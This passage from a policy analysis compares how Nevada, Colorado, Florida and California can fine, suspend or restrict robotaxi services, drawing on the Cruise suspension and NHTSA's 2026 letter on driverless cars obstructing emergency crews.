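Because of the safety condition, section 706B.280, read literally, gives the NTA no power to fine or suspend a company that breaks a rule the NTA administers without endangering anyone. Deliberately charging passengers more than the filed rate would be one such violation.

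The NTA's August 2026 orders raise the same problem, because they require prior approval for changes to a company's service boundary or operational design domain. If Waymo sent cars beyond the boundary without asking, the NTA would have to show that this was dangerous for some reason other than how the cars drive there.

The penalties fit violations that involve the company's conduct more than its software. For example, a company could endanger people by deliberately leaving its 24-hour emergency line unanswered, which has little to do with chapter 482A. When setting a fine, the NTA must consider the severity of the violation and the company's size, record and efforts to correct the problem.

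There is a reasonable argument for keeping the NTA, a transportation licensing agency, out of engineering disputes, but the legislature capped the fines that the agency responsible for the technology can impose at one-fortieth of the NTA's maximum. If a robotaxi company drove dangerously in Las Vegas and refused to stop, the most effective response would probably come from NHTSA, through a recall, or from a court.

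### Stopping a service in Colorado and Florida

Colorado's PUC can suspend or revoke a carrier's permit, after notice and a hearing, if the carrier breaks the PUC's rules, its orders or the terms of the permit. It can also impose civil penalties. Unlike in Nevada, the violation doesn't have to be willful and dangerous. If Waymo let its insurance lapse or ignored an order to produce records, the PUC could suspend or revoke the company's permit to sell rides.

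Suspending a permit for bad driving is harder because the 2017 preemption clause would require the suspension to rest on rules that apply equally to human drivers. Repeated traffic violations would be the obvious evidence, but police can't write the citations that would document them. Even with a suspended permit, Waymo could keep driving the cars empty under the safe harbor, as long as the system could still obey the law.

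Florida's autonomous vehicle statutes don't expressly authorize any agency to suspend a robotaxi service, and there is no permit to revoke. The Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles can suspend a robotaxi's registration if its required insurance lapses, as it can for any other car. A driverless car registered in Florida must also be able to obey traffic law, so the state could presumably challenge a company whose cars plainly can't, but the statutes set out no procedure for such a challenge.

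The least satisfactory part of Florida's law is that the state has no quick way to stop a robotaxi service after something has gone wrong. A legislature can sensibly decide not to examine cars before launch because it expects the companies to know more than its officials do, but that isn't a reason to leave the state unable to step in quickly afterward.

### California's suspension of Cruise

In October 2023, California used its power to stop the robotaxi service run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

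The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown officials the whole video. The CPUC also suspended the company's driverless passenger service.

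The DMV still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless operations in every other state, though those states had not ordered it to. It later paid $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's case over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to settle with the CPUC. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's case supports California's system, but only partly supports its reviews before launch. Both agencies had approved Cruise, and the CPUC had authorized its paid driverless service across San Francisco less than two months before the crash. The approvals did not prevent the crash, but the state could stop the service within weeks because Cruise held permits.

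Nevada's agencies would have much more limited legal options after the same crash in Las Vegas. The DMV could fine the company $2,500 if it found a violation of chapter 482A. The NTA couldn't base its case on the driving and would have to argue that misleading officials by itself willfully endangered the public. In Tampa, the company would probably decide whether to stop operating unless NHTSA or a court intervened.

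Regulators may hesitate to fully suspend a service that many people depend on. The California DMV can now impose a narrower restriction, such as its November order banning Waymo from freeways. That order does not apply in Nevada, Colorado or Florida. Waymo may have changed its operations there in response, but neither Colorado nor Florida law required it to.

### Robotaxis that obstruct police and firefighters

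NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, the day Waymo announced its four new cities. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had found a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with emergency crews. Some drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

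Morrison pointed out that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews can be fined or even jailed. He called the cars' failure a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". His description matters for enforcement because NHTSA's strongest power is over defects. If the agency treats blocking a fire engine as a defect in the robotaxi, it can seek a nationwide recall without waiting for states to change their traffic laws.

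The letter named no company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said Morrison almost certainly meant Waymo, which had the largest fleet and had been in several well-known incidents. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* called the letter a directive requiring solutions by the end of July. NHTSA called it a "call to action" and promised to schedule meetings with developers by then. The agency did not order a recall, but Morrison warned that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that failed to deal with serious safety problems.

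California already requires a robotaxi company to update its plan for dealing with emergency crews every year, give them a way to override the car manually and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send the company an electronic map of an area its cars must avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and it can lose part or all of its permit if cars stay in the area or enter it.

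These rules respond to real failures, but a company can send the instruction within the two-minute limit and still have a car stuck behind a fire engine or in traffic. Firefighters would then have to use the manual override, or a company employee would have to come and move the car.

The other states impose fewer specific duties. In Las Vegas, the NTA's order requires Waymo to give emergency crews a contact they can reach at any hour, but it doesn't include California's 30-second limit. Denver's fire department planned to hold training with Waymo in August to reduce the risk of the company's cars blocking an emergency response, but Colorado's 2017 act doesn't require companies to take part. Florida's autonomous vehicle statutes have no rule like California's on emergency zones. The state's general rules about giving way to emergency vehicles still apply to the cars, but there is the same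 uncertainty over whom to ticket.

### Colorado's plans for 2027

Colorado lawmakers are considering measures for the 2027 session that would create a way to ticket driverless cars and give disabled passengers help getting into them, Doerfler reported on 4 December 2026.

The legislature could solve the ticketing problem fairly simply by making the company or the registered owner responsible for moving violations whenever the driving system is engaged. This would fit the principle behind the 2017 act, because the company would answer for the same traffic rules as a human driver. Legislators would still have to choose between an ordinary fine and a notice like California's. Colorado has no DMV permit that a notice could put at risk, so a notice alone would do little unless it went to the PUC or another agency with power over the company.

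Kevin Bommer of the Colorado Municipal League complained that nobody is in charge. A ticketing law would partly address that by giving police a company to name on the ticket, but it wouldn't help a passenger during a ride. Amir Behzadan, a civil engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted passengers to have a button that shuts off the system, like the safety cord on a treadmill.

Opponents of new restrictions can cite an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding, reported by the Sun, that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. This is a good argument against requiring a person behind the wheel, as Colorado's two vetoed bills would have done for heavy trucks, but a weak argument against tickets, because careful human drivers are also fined when caught speeding.

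A robotaxi has no driver to fold a wheelchair, guide a blind passenger to the door or lower a ramp. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* argues that companies won't provide wheelchair-accessible service unless state laws require it. Its main example is Atlanta, where Georgia law didn't require an alternative for wheelchair users and Waymo launched without one.

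Nevada's rule would not fully meet that objection, since a company without an accessible car may refer the passenger to another provider. A stronger Colorado law could require a share of each fleet to be accessible or set a maximum waiting time. Companies might argue that this would raise their costs or delay new services, especially while few accessible robotaxis exist. Stationing employees at pickup points would be a cheaper first step, but they couldn't easily help someone at home.

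### Nevada, Florida and Congress

Nevada officials have shown some willingness to revisit their rules through the DMV's traffic-safety working group. The group can improve forms and communication, but it can't raise the $2,500 fine or remove the words "unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A" from the NTA's penalties. Only the legislature can make those changes, and its next regular session begins in February 2027. The most useful change would be to let either the DMV or the NTA suspend a service for dangerous driving. Companies would have reason to resist this, because an official could then stop a service over a technical dispute.

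Florida's 2026 bills to bring back human operators failed. A narrower bill requiring traffic tickets to be issued to the company would leave driverless service legal and might attract less opposition.

U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July. It would create standard procedures for robotaxi companies whose cars encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). ABC7 San Francisco reported in *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) that San Francisco leaders supported the bill and that its backers expect national standards to keep the cars from impeding emergency work.

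National procedures would help most in places like Tampa and Denver, where state law doesn't set out detailed procedures. They could matter less in San Diego, or weaken the rules there if Congress set a lower standard and barred states from exceeding it. The SELF DRIVE Act poses a larger risk to state powers because it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles. Supporters of a single national system can argue that a company shouldn't have to satisfy a different regulator in each state, while opponents can point to Cruise, which a state agency stopped. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.
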